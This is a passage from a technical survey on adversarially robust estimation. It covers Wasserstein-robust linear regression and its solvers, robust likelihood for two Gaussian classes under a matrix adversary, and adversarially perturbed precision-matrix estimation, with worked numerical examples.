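An exact fit reproduces the noise in the answers, so a budget below the threshold gives no protection against that noise. But if an attacker can shift new examples by up to $\varepsilon'$ in the same norm, the root-mean-square test error of any linear model rises by at most $\varepsilon'\|\beta\|_*$, and the interpolator has the smallest $\|\beta\|_*$ of all exact fits. This guarantee can become very weak if the attacker's budget uses a different norm. The coefficients with the smallest Euclidean length can have an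 $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt d$ times that length, where $d$ is the number of features, and the bound depends on the $\ell_1$ norm if the attacker can change every feature a little.

### Error rates, and a radius that does not depend on the noise

So far the radius has described an opponent. A learner can also use it to limit overfitting when the only disturbance is noise in the answers. Suppose $y=X\beta^\star+e$, where $\beta^\star$ is the true coefficient vector and $e$ is the noise. The in-sample error, $\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^\star)\|_2^2$, measures how far the fitted predictions are from the noiseless answers. Stefansson and colleagues prove that if

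$$\varepsilon>\frac{2\|X^\top e\|}{n\,M_q(e)},$$

then the in-sample error is at most

$$6\,\varepsilon\,\|\beta^\star\|_*\,M_q(e)+2\,\varepsilon^2\|\beta^\star\|_*^2 .$$

The right-hand side of the condition is twice the radius at which the zero solution becomes optimal if the answers are pure noise. It does not depend on the noise level, since doubling $e$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The corresponding condition for the Lasso's penalty strength, which Ribeiro and colleagues quote, is proportional to the noise, so a learner has to estimate the noise level before choosing the penalty. The robust objective adjusts to the noise automatically because its middle term multiplies the norm of the coefficients by the size of the residuals, which grow with the noise.

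If the noise is independent and Gaussian, and the features have entries of at most $M$ in absolute value, a radius proportional to $M\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ satisfies the condition with high probability. The error bound then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for every $p$ from 2 to infinity. Ribeiro and colleagues had proved the same rate for $p=\infty$ with larger constants. They also showed that, in this setting, the radius their guarantee requires exceeds the threshold for an exact fit once $n$ is large enough.

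In practice, the learner can draw artificial noise $\xi$ and compute the ratio of $\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty$ to $\|\xi\|_1$. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes, adversarial training with a radius proportional to this ratio did about as well as a Lasso with its penalty strength chosen by five-fold cross-validation.

The error shrinks faster, like $1/n$, if the budget uses the max-norm, at most $s$ of the true coefficients are nonzero for a fixed $s$, and the data satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which excludes near-duplicate features. This condition requires a constant $\kappa>0$, the same for all sample sizes, such that $\frac1n\|Xv\|_2^2\ge\kappa^2\|v\|_2^2$ for every vector $v$ whose absolute entries outside some set of $s$ features sum to at most three times the sum of those inside.

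Stefansson and colleagues tested both predicted rates. For the fast rate, $1/n$, they used ten independent features, five true coefficients equal to 3, and noise with standard deviation 0.5. For the slow rate, $1/\sqrt n$, they used two features with correlation $1-3/\sqrt n$, true coefficients $(2,-1)$ and the same noise. Averaged over ten runs, the errors closely followed the predicted rates for all four values of $p$. The slow-rate test covered only sample sizes from 4,096 to 10,240, but this range is enough to tell the two rates apart.

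The slow rate in this test comes from the penalty and would not affect ordinary least squares. Replacing the coefficients $(2,-1)$ with $(1,0)$ lowers their $\ell_1$ norm from 3 to 1 and adds only $6/\sqrt n$ to the in-sample error, because the two features are nearly identical. The penalty's strength also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error however large the sample is. At $n=10{,}000$ the replacement adds 0.06 to the error, whereas the expected in-sample error of least squares is $0.5^2\times2/n=0.00005$. However, least squares estimates the individual coefficients much less precisely than the predictions.

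The guarantees are also loose. In the fast-rate test with $n=10{,}000$ and the theorem's failure parameter set to 5%, the recommended radius is about 0.08, which makes the general bound above about 6.7. By comparison, the variance of the noiseless answers is 15, and least squares has an expected error of 0.00025. The theory supports the way the radius should shrink, but the bound is of little use as an error estimate. The rates are also the same for every $p$, so they are no basis for choosing one, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the choice ever makes a large difference.

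The error bounds above don't require the Wasserstein ball to contain the true distribution, so they avoid the large radius needed to guarantee that it does. According to Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, the known guarantee needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ in $d > 2$ dimensions. With ten features and a million examples, $n^{-1/10}$ is 0.25, while $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001.

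Aolaritei and colleagues study the case where $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. For independent Gaussian features of equal variance, they prove that the squared estimation error per coefficient converges to a constant, which the learner can compute by solving an optimisation problem with at most four scalar variables. For $p=2$, the exact result also requires an upper bound on $d/n$. The learner can compare this limiting error across radii and choose the radius that minimises it. But the limiting error depends on the noise distribution, so finding the best radius, rather than a safe one, requires some knowledge of the noise.

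### Two ways to compute the solution

For $p=2$ and $p=\infty$, the robust loss is an explicit convex function, which standard software can minimise. For other values of $p$, the problem still includes how the adversary divides the budget. Stefansson and colleagues propose two solvers.

The saddle-point solver removes the division with the identity $a^2=\max_{\alpha\ge0}(\alpha a-\alpha^2/4)$ for $a\ge0$. Applying it to every squared term and then maximising over the allowances $t_i$ shows that $n$ times the robust loss equals

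$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\ \Big[n^{1/p}\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\|\alpha\|_q+\sum_i\big(\alpha_i|z_i|-\tfrac14\alpha_i^2\big)\Big].$$

At the maximum, $\alpha_i$ is twice the size of the perturbed residual. The expression is convex in $\beta$, but the solver also requires it to be concave in the variables it maximises over, and the term $\|\alpha\|_q$ is convex in $\alpha$. Substituting $s_i=\alpha_i^q$ fixes this. The term becomes $(\sum_i s_i)^{1/q}$, which is concave in $s$, and the other terms are also concave in $s$. Software for convex-concave saddle problems can then find $\beta$ and $s$ together.

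The second solver handles only the max-norm, where $\|\beta\|_*=\|\beta\|_1$, and reduces the problem to a series of ridge regressions. It uses the fact that $(\sum_j|w_j|)^2$ is the smallest value of $\sum_jw_j^2/\eta_j$ over positive weights $\eta_j$ that sum to 1. When the weights are fixed, the absolute values are replaced by a weighted sum of squares, as in ridge regression. The steps are as follows.

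1. Start from the ridge solution with coefficient $n\varepsilon^2$.
2. Compute the residuals and the adversary's best allowances $t_i$. For $2<p<\infty$ this uses the dual. At a trial price $\gamma$, each example has a one-variable problem with a single peak, and the solver adjusts the price by minimising a convex function of $\gamma$.
3. Give example $i$ the weight $w_i=1+t_i\|\beta\|_1/|z_i|$, and give coefficient $j$ the ridge penalty $g_j=\frac1{|\beta_j|}\cdot\frac1n\sum_it_i\big(|z_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_1\big)$.
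4. Minimise $\frac1n\sum_iw_iz_i^2+\sum_jg_j\beta_j^2$ by solving one linear system, and return to step 2 until the coefficients stop changing.

A small constant added under a square root prevents division by zero. In the case with residuals 1 and 3 and a dual norm of 5, the per-example budget gives the two examples weights of 1.5 and 1.17. The larger weight goes to the example the model already fits better, which is how the method drives small residuals to zero. With $p=2$ both weights are 1.22, so the solver changes only the penalties.

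Step 4 updates the learner's coefficients while keeping the adversary's allowances fixed. Apart from the effect of the small constant, no step can increase the robust loss, whereas alternating moves of this kind cycled in the toy problem at the start of the report. The weights from step 3 ensure that the old allowances remain the adversary's best choice in the reweighted problem, whatever the new coefficients are. The ridge objective is therefore an upper bound on the robust loss and equals it at the current coefficients.

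On the fast-rate data, the two solvers' robust losses differed by only $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$. The reweighted ridge solver was several orders of magnitude faster for $p=2$ and $p=\infty$, and slightly faster for $p=3$ and $p=6$, where finding the allowances takes most of the computation. Stefansson and colleagues don't know how much of the speed difference is due to the saddle-point formulation and how much to the software.

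### The price of caution, and regret as an alternative

Even with unlimited data, a robust fit predicts worse than least squares when there is no adversary. Mehrabi and colleagues study this trade-off for $p=2$ and Euclidean costs. The true coefficients minimize the ordinary risk (the expected squared error), so shrinking them a little barely changes it, but the robust loss falls in proportion to the shrinkage. Unless the true coefficients are zero, no model minimizes both the ordinary risk and the robust loss.

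In one example, the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true coefficient vector has length 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the radius is 0.5. By symmetry, the robust solution is a multiple $c$ of the true coefficient vector. Its ordinary risk is $1+(1-c)^2$ and its robust loss is $(\sqrt{1+(1-c)^2}+0.5c)^2$.

| Method | $c$ | Ordinary risk | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
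| Robust solution | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| Ridge with penalty $\varepsilon^2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$ | 0.80 | 1.04 | 2.02 |

If the noise has standard deviation 3, the robust solution is zero, although the features are as informative about the noiseless answers as before. Ridge still gives $c=0.8$. The robust solution drops to zero because it depends on the residuals, and this same dependence lets a learner choose the radius without estimating the noise.

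Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, address this kind of problem by minimising worst-case regret instead of worst-case risk. Regret is the risk of the chosen model minus the risk of the best linear model for the *same* distribution. The subtraction removes noise that no linear model could predict, which may make up much of the worst-case risk. The learner sees one distribution and is judged on another within a 2-Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$. The adversary may change the answers as well as the features. Each example may have $m$ answers, so the coefficients form a matrix $A$.

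They compare four methods. The first is least squares. The second minimises the worst-case risk, like the robust solutions above. The third minimises the worst-case regret, for which they derive an exact convex formulation. The fourth minimises the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared spectral norm of $A$. With one answer per example, the spectral norm is the Euclidean length, so the fourth method is ordinary ridge regression, the third row of the table above.

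How much regret is unavoidable depends on a condition number. With one answer per example it is

$$\kappa=1+\|\beta^\star\|_2^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. Noise matters even for regret because an adversary can make a weakly varying feature correlate with it. Nietert and Kuhn prove that over all problems with condition number at most $\kappa$, the best possible worst-case regret is $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ up to a constant factor. The minimum-regret method and the spectral-norm penalty both achieve this. Least squares can have unlimited regret, because a nearby distribution with an almost constant feature can lead it to choose enormous coefficients.

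Minimising the worst-case risk also achieves the optimal rate when there are few answers per example, or when the noise is concentrated in a few directions. So for ordinary regression with one answer, excessive caution increases the worst-case regret by at most a constant factor. In the noisy example above, $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ is 2.75, while ignoring the features gives a regret of 1 if nothing shifts. But with many noisy answers, if $\kappa\ge2$ and there are at least as many features as answers, the worst-case regret of the risk-based method is about $\sqrt m$ times the optimum.

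Their main experiment shows how this happens. There are as many features as answers, and each answer equals its feature plus independent noise, except that the first answer has no noise. The adversary shrinks the first feature by a factor of $m^{1/4}$, so least squares makes the first coefficient too large by the same factor. With 200 features and the exact second moments, least squares gives 3.76 instead of the correct value of 1, and its regret is 7.6. The risk-based method also gives 3.76. It assumes an adversary that uses the whole budget on the 199 noisy answers, where the residuals are large, so the learner has no reason to shrink the coefficient for the one answer that seems to fit perfectly. It does shrink the other coefficients slightly, and its regret is 8.1. The spectral-norm penalty reduces the first coefficient to almost exactly 1, with a regret of 0.003.

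This design suits the spectral-norm penalty unusually well because all the true coefficients are equal, so the penalty can cap the largest one with almost no harm to the rest. Nietert and Kuhn tuned the example to expose the weakness of the risk-based method, and they warn that the differences may not hold in general. In simulations with finite samples, the regret of the risk-based method grew roughly like the square root of the dimension, while that of the two alternatives did not grow. The ranking also depended on the radius the learner assumed. The spectral-norm penalty did best when the assumed radius was below the true one, and the minimum-regret method did best at most larger values. When the assumed radius was far too large, plain least squares beat all three.

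## Separating two Gaussian classes when the adversary chooses a matrix

Ilyas and colleagues study a classification problem with an average budget, in which the adversary picks a single matrix and applies it to every example. They wanted to explain an experiment on CIFAR-10. They perturbed each training image slightly, until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, most of the new labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. They use two Gaussian classes to study these features exactly.

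### The task

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the example $x$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_*$ and covariance $\Sigma_*$. The learner fits a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the parameters that make the data most probable. It then predicts the sign of $x\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying each example by its label merges the two classes into one, so the learner only has to fit a single Gaussian. With $v=x-\mu$, the loss for one sample is, up to a constant,

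$$\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac12\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v .$$

The adversary moves the sample, so it can raise only the second term. This term is half the squared distance from the mean, measured in learned standard deviations.

Rotating the coordinates makes $\Sigma_*$ diagonal without changing any Euclidean length. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the true variances and $\hat\sigma_i^2$ the learned ones. The running example has two features with true variances of 1 and 0.01. The second feature is the non-robust one because, after an ordinary fit, a shift of 0.1 in it counts as much as a shift of 1 in the first, although the shift is only a tenth as large for a Euclidean adversary.

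### A separate multiplier for every sample

Suppose first that the adversary can move each sample by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. It maximises a convex function over a ball, but this is one of the easy cases. Setting the derivative of the squared distance equal to a multiple $\lambda$ of the derivative of $\|\delta\|_2^2$ gives

$$\delta_i=\frac{v_i}{\lambda\hat\sigma_i^2-1},\qquad \sum_i\frac{v_i^2}{(\lambda\hat\sigma_i^2-1)^2}=\varepsilon^2 .$$

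For a maximum, $\lambda$ must be at least the inverse of the smallest learned variance.

The adversary solves only one equation, but it contains $v$, so every sample has its own multiplier $\lambda$. With learned variances of 1.19 and 0.137 and $\varepsilon=0.285$, the sample $v=(1,0.1)$ has $\lambda=10$ and $v=(1,0.3)$ has $\lambda\approx15.1$. The learner would have to average over all these solutions, so the best covariance has no simple formula.

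Ilyas and colleagues also object that the expectation over samples comes between the minimum and the maximum. That is harmless in itself, because a per-example problem splits into one maximisation per sample.

### One matrix for all samples

They therefore change the adversary. It now picks a diagonal matrix $M$ and moves every sample from $x$ to $x+Mv$, subject to

$$\mathbb E\,\|Mv\|_2^2=\varepsilon^2 .$$

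The appendix writes this expected squared size as $\varepsilon^2$ when defining the budget but as $\varepsilon$ when bounding the multiplier. Here it is always $\varepsilon^2$, so $\varepsilon$ is a length.

The same calculation as before gives

$$M=(\lambda\Sigma-I)^{-1},$$

with one $\lambda$ for the whole distribution. The adversary stretches the data away from the mean, most strongly along the features with the smallest learned variances.

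An adversary restricted to linear perturbations is as strong as one that can choose any perturbation for each sample, subject only to a budget of $\varepsilon^2$ on the mean squared size. Once the multiplier is fixed, the unrestricted adversary's problem splits by sample, as with the Wasserstein budget in regression, and its best reply is still $Mv$. Perturbations of length at most $\varepsilon$ also satisfy the average budget, so the matrix problem is an upper bound on the per-example problem in every dimension.

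With the multiplier fixed at some $C$, it is easy to see which data make the ordinary fit fragile. The adversary raises the expected squared distance by

$$\sum_i\Big(1+\frac1{C\sigma_i^2-1}\Big)^2-d ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For variances of 1 and 0.01 and $C=200$, the increase is 3.01. If both variances were 0.505, which leaves their sum unchanged, it would be 0.04. Ilyas and colleagues prove that equal variances always minimise this increase at a given sum. They attribute vulnerability to a mismatch between the adversary's measure of distance and the one implied by the data. Their theorem states the penalty as $C\|\delta\|_2$, but the adversary's gain would then be unlimited, and the derivation in fact requires the squared norm. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, made the same observation about mismatched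 norms independently.

### The learned covariance

Now the learner replies. By Danskin's theorem it may hold $M$ fixed while it differentiates. Against a fixed $M$, maximum likelihood recovers the true mean and sets each learned variance to the variance of the stretched data:

$$\Sigma=(I+M)^2\,\Sigma_* .$$

This is a fixed-point equation, because $M$ itself depends on $\Sigma$. Inserting $M=(\lambda\Sigma-I)^{-1}$ and taking square roots reduces it to a quadratic equation for each learned standard deviation:

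$$\hat\sigma_i^2-\sigma_i\hat\sigma_i-\frac1\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\tfrac12\Big(\sigma_i+\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+4/\lambda}\Big).$$

Squaring this gives the formula of Ilyas and colleagues,

$$\Sigma=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

The multiplier follows from the budget. The adversary's root-mean-square movement in coordinate $i$ is $\hat\sigma_i-\sigma_i$, which equals $1/(\lambda\hat\sigma_i)$, and therefore

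$$\varepsilon^2=\sum_i(\hat\sigma_i-\sigma_i)^2=\frac1{\lambda^2}\sum_i\frac1{\hat\sigma_i^2}.$$

For the running example with $\lambda=10$, the adversary multiplies the standard deviation of the first feature by 1.09 and that of the second by 3.70, so the learned standard deviations are 1.092 and 0.370. The learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, and their ratio falls from 100 to about 9. The expected squared perturbation is $0.0084+0.0730\approx0.081$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.285$.

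| $\lambda$ | $\varepsilon$ | Learned variances | Ratio | Share of the budget on the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0 | 1 and 0.01 | 100 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 1.00 and 0.012 | 84 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.063 | 1.02 and 0.026 | 39 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.285 | 1.19 and 0.137 | 8.7 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.62 and 1.11 | 2.4 | 70% |

As the budget grows, the learned covariance approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so the learner treats all directions more alike. For small budgets, $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

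Ilyas and colleagues state the formula only for budgets below some threshold, to exclude multipliers at which $M$ is not a true maximum. This restriction is unnecessary because the formula always gives $\lambda\hat\sigma_i^2>1$, as a maximum requires, and the budget falls steadily from infinity to zero as $\lambda$ grows, so every budget has exactly one solution. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* (Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2018) obtains the same variances for every positive radius in a related estimation problem.

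The formula also helps explain why the gradients of robust models often look more meaningful to people. The gradient of the classifier's score is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the direction from one class to the other is $\mu$. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest learned variance, the cosine of the angle between them can be as low as $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. In the example, the angle for the worst choice of $\mu$ falls from 79 degrees under the ordinary fit to 53 degrees under the robust one.

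### Do the two adversaries agree in high dimension?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that replacing the adversary hardly matters when there are many features. They cite *Adaptive Estimation of a Quadratic Functional by Model Selection* (Laurent and Massart, 2000) for the result that the norm of a Gaussian vector concentrates, meaning it is nearly the same for almost all samples. The length $\|Mv\|_2$ would then almost always be close to $\varepsilon$. They conclude that the two problems become identical as $d\to\infty$, and that the difference shrinks exponentially.

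A large $d$ is not enough for this. Let $w_i$ be the share of the budget that the adversary spends on coordinate $i$. At the true mean, $\|Mv\|_2^2$ is $\varepsilon^2$ times a weighted average of squared standard normal variables with weights $w_i$, so its standard deviation relative to its mean is

$$\sqrt{2\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This becomes small only if no small group of coordinates has much of the budget. If all $d$ coordinates have equal shares, it is $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 2.6% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. The probability of a relative deviation of any fixed size then falls exponentially with $d$, but the typical deviation shrinks only like $1/\sqrt d$.

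The shares are proportional to $1/\hat\sigma_i^2$, so a few features with very small variances can take most of the budget. In the running example, the second feature takes 90% and the relative standard deviation is 128%. About a third of the samples move farther than $\varepsilon$. A sample two standard deviations from the mean in the second feature moves by at least 0.54, nearly twice $\varepsilon$. Adding more features does not always reduce the relative standard deviation. If each variance is half the one before and the budget is small compared with the smallest standard deviation, the last feature takes about half of the budget however many features there are, and the relative standard deviation stays near 82%.

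How fast the variances decrease therefore matters more than the dimension. For example, if the variance of feature $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the inverse variances grow slowly enough for a small budget to spread over many features. With 3,072 features, the largest share is about 0.1% and the relative standard deviation is 3.4%.

Even without concentration, the two robust *losses* are never far apart. A per-example adversary can move coordinate $i$ of every sample away from the mean by exactly $p_i$, the matrix adversary's root-mean-square movement in that coordinate. Each perturbation then has length exactly $\varepsilon$. The expected squared distances under the two adversaries are

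$$\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_ip_i+p_i^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\frac{(\sigma_i+p_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}.$$

They differ only in the middle term, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ for the per-example adversary because the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is 0.80 standard deviations. That term is at most half of the right-hand total, so the per-example adversary achieves at least 90% of the matrix adversary's expected squared distance in any dimension. The geometric mean of the learned variances is therefore at most about 10% smaller in the per-example problem.

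In the running example, the expected squared distance at the learned covariance is 2 under the matrix adversary and between 1.89 and 2 under the per-example adversary. The matrix problem is therefore a good surrogate for the per-example likelihood problem, even when the concentration argument fails, although the individual perturbations can still differ a lot.

### Likelihood is not classification error

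An adversary who attacks the likelihood moves each sample away from the mean of its own class. Half of the samples lie on the side of that mean away from the decision boundary, and the attack makes many of them easier to classify. An adversary who wants to cause errors would instead move every sample towards the boundary.

Bhagoji and colleagues solve this second problem exactly, for two equally likely Gaussian classes with the same covariance and a per-example budget. The adversary does best to shift one class by a fixed vector $-z$ and the other by $+z$, which brings the means closer together. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest value of $\sqrt{(\mu_*-z)^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}(\mu_*-z)}$ over all $z$ within the budget. The lowest error that any classifier can guarantee under attack is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\alpha$, and a linear classifier attains it. For a Euclidean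 budget smaller than the length of $\mu_*$, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the weights of this classifier as

$$(\Sigma_*+\tau I)^{-1}\mu_*,\qquad\text{where}\quad \tau\,\|(\Sigma_*+\tau I)^{-1}\mu_*\|_2=\varepsilon .$$

This is again a covariance plus a multiple $\tau$ of the identity, but $\tau$ depends on the class mean. The covariance learned by robust likelihood does not depend on the mean, which can lead to bad classifiers. The table uses the variances of the running example and an adversary who can move every example by up to 0.285.

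| Class mean | Classifier | Second weight ÷ first | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | ordinary likelihood | 20 | 1.3% | 62.5% |
| (1, 0.2) | robust likelihood | 1.7 | 9.2% | 22.2% |
| (1, 0.2) | lowest error under attack | 0.9 | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| (1, 0.5) | ordinary likelihood | 50 | < 0.01% | 1.1% |
| (1, 0.5) | robust likelihood | 4.3 | 0.2% | 4.1% |
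| (1, 0.5) | lowest error under attack | 21.8 | < 0.01% | 0.9% |

When the second feature has a mean of 0.2, the adversary can reverse its relation to the label. Robust likelihood largely ignores the feature and comes close to the optimum. When the mean is 0.5, the feature still predicts the label after the attack, but robust likelihood discounts it just as strongly, and its error under attack is nearly four times that of the ordinary fit. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior belief about which features to use, and at a mean of 0.5 that prior is wrong. Their formula correctly describes how an adversary changes a fitted covariance, but using it doesn't reliably produce a robust classifier.

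Restricting to diagonal matrices loses no generality under a Euclidean budget, because rotating the coordinates does not change that budget. The covariance formula does not carry over to a max-norm budget, which rotation does change. The classification result of Bhagoji and colleagues covers every norm, including the max-norm.

### What later work has made of the model

Later research has mostly kept the two Gaussian classes and replaced likelihood with classification error. One of its main themes, shown in the first half of the table, is the trade-off between accuracy with and without an attack. Kumano proves that this trade-off can persist even with unlimited data. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a 2023 paper showed that unequal class sizes can also prevent a single classifier from minimising both kinds of error. Another theme is learning from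 finite samples, for which *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) derives the best possible error rates and gives an efficient estimator that achieves them.

Kumano applies the model to transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transformer can learn a new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. For a simplified linear version, Kumano proves that adversarial training on many Gaussian tasks produces a network that approaches the lowest possible error under attack on new tasks, even though the examples in its input are unperturbed. Ordinary training does not achieve this if the class mean has components along directions with different variances. If all the variances are equal, ordinary training is optimal, which agrees with the explanation by mismatched distances. For standard transformers tested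 on pairs of classes from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

In the Gaussian example, the second feature is both informative and easy to attack because its variance is small. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) separates these properties by dividing the features into blocks whose usefulness and robustness can vary independently.

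Non-robust features also can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial perturbations can be constructed so that a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots of a particular set of network weights. The Gaussian model has no such bugs because its learner knows the true distribution and is vulnerable only through features that predict the label.

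## Estimating an inverse covariance matrix from perturbed samples

The Gaussian classifier in the last section weights its features by an inverse covariance matrix, and its learner knew the true distribution. In practice, the learner has to estimate this inverse from a limited number of samples, which may contain errors. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (Xie, 2026) lets an adversary perturb every sample before the learner fits the matrix.

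### What the precision matrix shows, and when its estimate fails

The inverse of a covariance matrix is called the precision matrix. A covariance measures whether two variables move together for any reason, including the influence of a third variable. For Gaussian data, an off-diagonal entry of the precision matrix is zero exactly when the two variables are independent once all the others are known. Suppose three variables form a chain, with

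$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0.5&1&0.5\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1&0.5\\-1&2&-1\\0.5&-1&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first and third variables have a covariance of 0.5, but the zero in $C$ means they are linked only through the second. Researchers use such zeros to find which genes, brain regions or banks are directly linked.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be samples of $d$ variables with mean zero, and let $S$ be their sample covariance matrix. Maximum likelihood minimises

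$$-\log\det C+\frac1n\sum_i x_i^\top Cx_i$$

over positive definite matrices $C$, that is, symmetric matrices with only positive eigenvalues. This is twice the loss of the last section, written in terms of the inverse. If $S$ is invertible, the solution is $S^{-1}$. With more variables than samples, some direction has no sample variance at all. The learner can then raise the precision in that direction forever, which lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so no minimum exists. With the single sample $(2,0)$, for instance, the matrix with diagonal $(1/4,k)$ has a loss of $1+\log4-\log k$, which falls without limit as $k$ grows. Even when $S$ is invertible, its smallest eigenvalues tend to be too small and its largest too large, as Nguyen and colleagues note, and inversion magnifies the errors in the small ones.

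The usual remedy is to add an $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda\sum_{j,k}|C_{jk}|$, which guarantees a unique solution and sets many entries to zero. Xie instead solves the min-max problem

$$\min_{C\succ0}\ -\log\det C+\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}(x_i+\delta_i)^\top C(x_i+\delta_i),$$

where $C\succ0$ means that $C$ is positive definite.

### Euclidean perturbations need one multiplier per sample

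For a Euclidean budget, the adversary maximises a convex quadratic function over a ball. Put a price $\lambda$ on the squared length of the perturbation. If $\lambda$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of $C$, the adversary's best reply is $\delta=(\lambda I-C)^{-1}Cx$, the same linear reply as in the last section. Inserting it gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}(x+\delta)^\top C(x+\delta)=x^\top Cx+\inf_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon^2+x^\top C(\lambda I-C)^{-1}Cx\big\}.$$

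Duality usually gives only an upper bound on the maximum when a maximisation problem is not concave. Maximising a quadratic function under a single quadratic constraint is an exception, where the bound equals the maximum.

The last term contains an inverse, but a standard identity for block matrices (the Schur complement) turns it into a linear condition. A number $t$ is at least $x^\top C(\lambda I-C)^{-1}Cx$ exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which the symbol $\succeq0$ expresses. The learner can therefore solve

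$$\min_{C,\lambda_i,t_i}\ -\log\det C+\frac1n\sum_i\big(x_i^\top Cx_i+\lambda_i\varepsilon^2+t_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}t_i&x_i^\top C\\Cx_i&\lambda_iI-C\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

This is a semidefinite programme with an added log-determinant, a convex problem that interior-point methods can handle.

Xie's version uses a single $\lambda$ instead of a separate $\lambda_i$ for each sample. The proof derives the dual for one sample correctly but then moves the minimisation over $\lambda$ outside the average, as if every sample had the same optimal multiplier. Sharing a multiplier can only raise the minimum, so Xie's programme gives an upper bound on the per-example robust loss. The programme is exact for an average budget, $\frac1n\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2\le\varepsilon^2$, because this single constraint has a single multiplier. Using separate multipliers for the per-example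 budget adds only $n-1$ variables and keeps the programme convex.

### The Wasserstein shrinkage estimator

The programme with one multiplier has the same solution as an earlier method by Nguyen and colleagues, who fit a normal distribution to the samples and let the adversary replace it with any other normal distribution within a 2-Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$. They prefer this distance to the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence because the divergence is infinite when $S$ is singular, which is when the learner most needs help.

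Mixtures of normal distributions are generally not normal, so the set of distributions the adversary can choose from is not convex. Nguyen and colleagues still obtain a convex problem by using an explicit formula for the distance between two normal distributions. When the means are equal and the covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, this distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the square roots of the covariance matrices. Restricting the adversary to normal distributions does not weaken it, because its best response under an average budget is linear, and a linear map keeps a normal distribution normal. The estimated precision matrix stays the same if the adversary can also shift the mean.

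If the learner does not know in advance which entries of the inverse covariance matrix are zero, the solution is the covariance formula from the Gaussian classifier, with the sample covariance $S$ in place of the true one. The formula is explicit except for the multiplier $\lambda$, which a bisection search finds. Most of the computation goes into the eigenvalues of $S$. For the single sample $(2,0)$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the sample variances of 4 and 0 become 5.60 and 0.87, so the estimate exists even though the ordinary one does not.

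Nguyen and colleagues call the result a shrinkage estimator because every eigenvalue of the estimated precision matrix shrinks towards zero as the radius grows. The eigenvalues keep their order, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest falls towards 1. The method does not produce zero entries in the matrix by itself. A learner who knows that certain entries are zero can add this as a constraint, but then needs a numerical algorithm. The one Nguyen and colleagues propose handles up to about 10,000 variables on an ordinary computer.

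### A check with one variable

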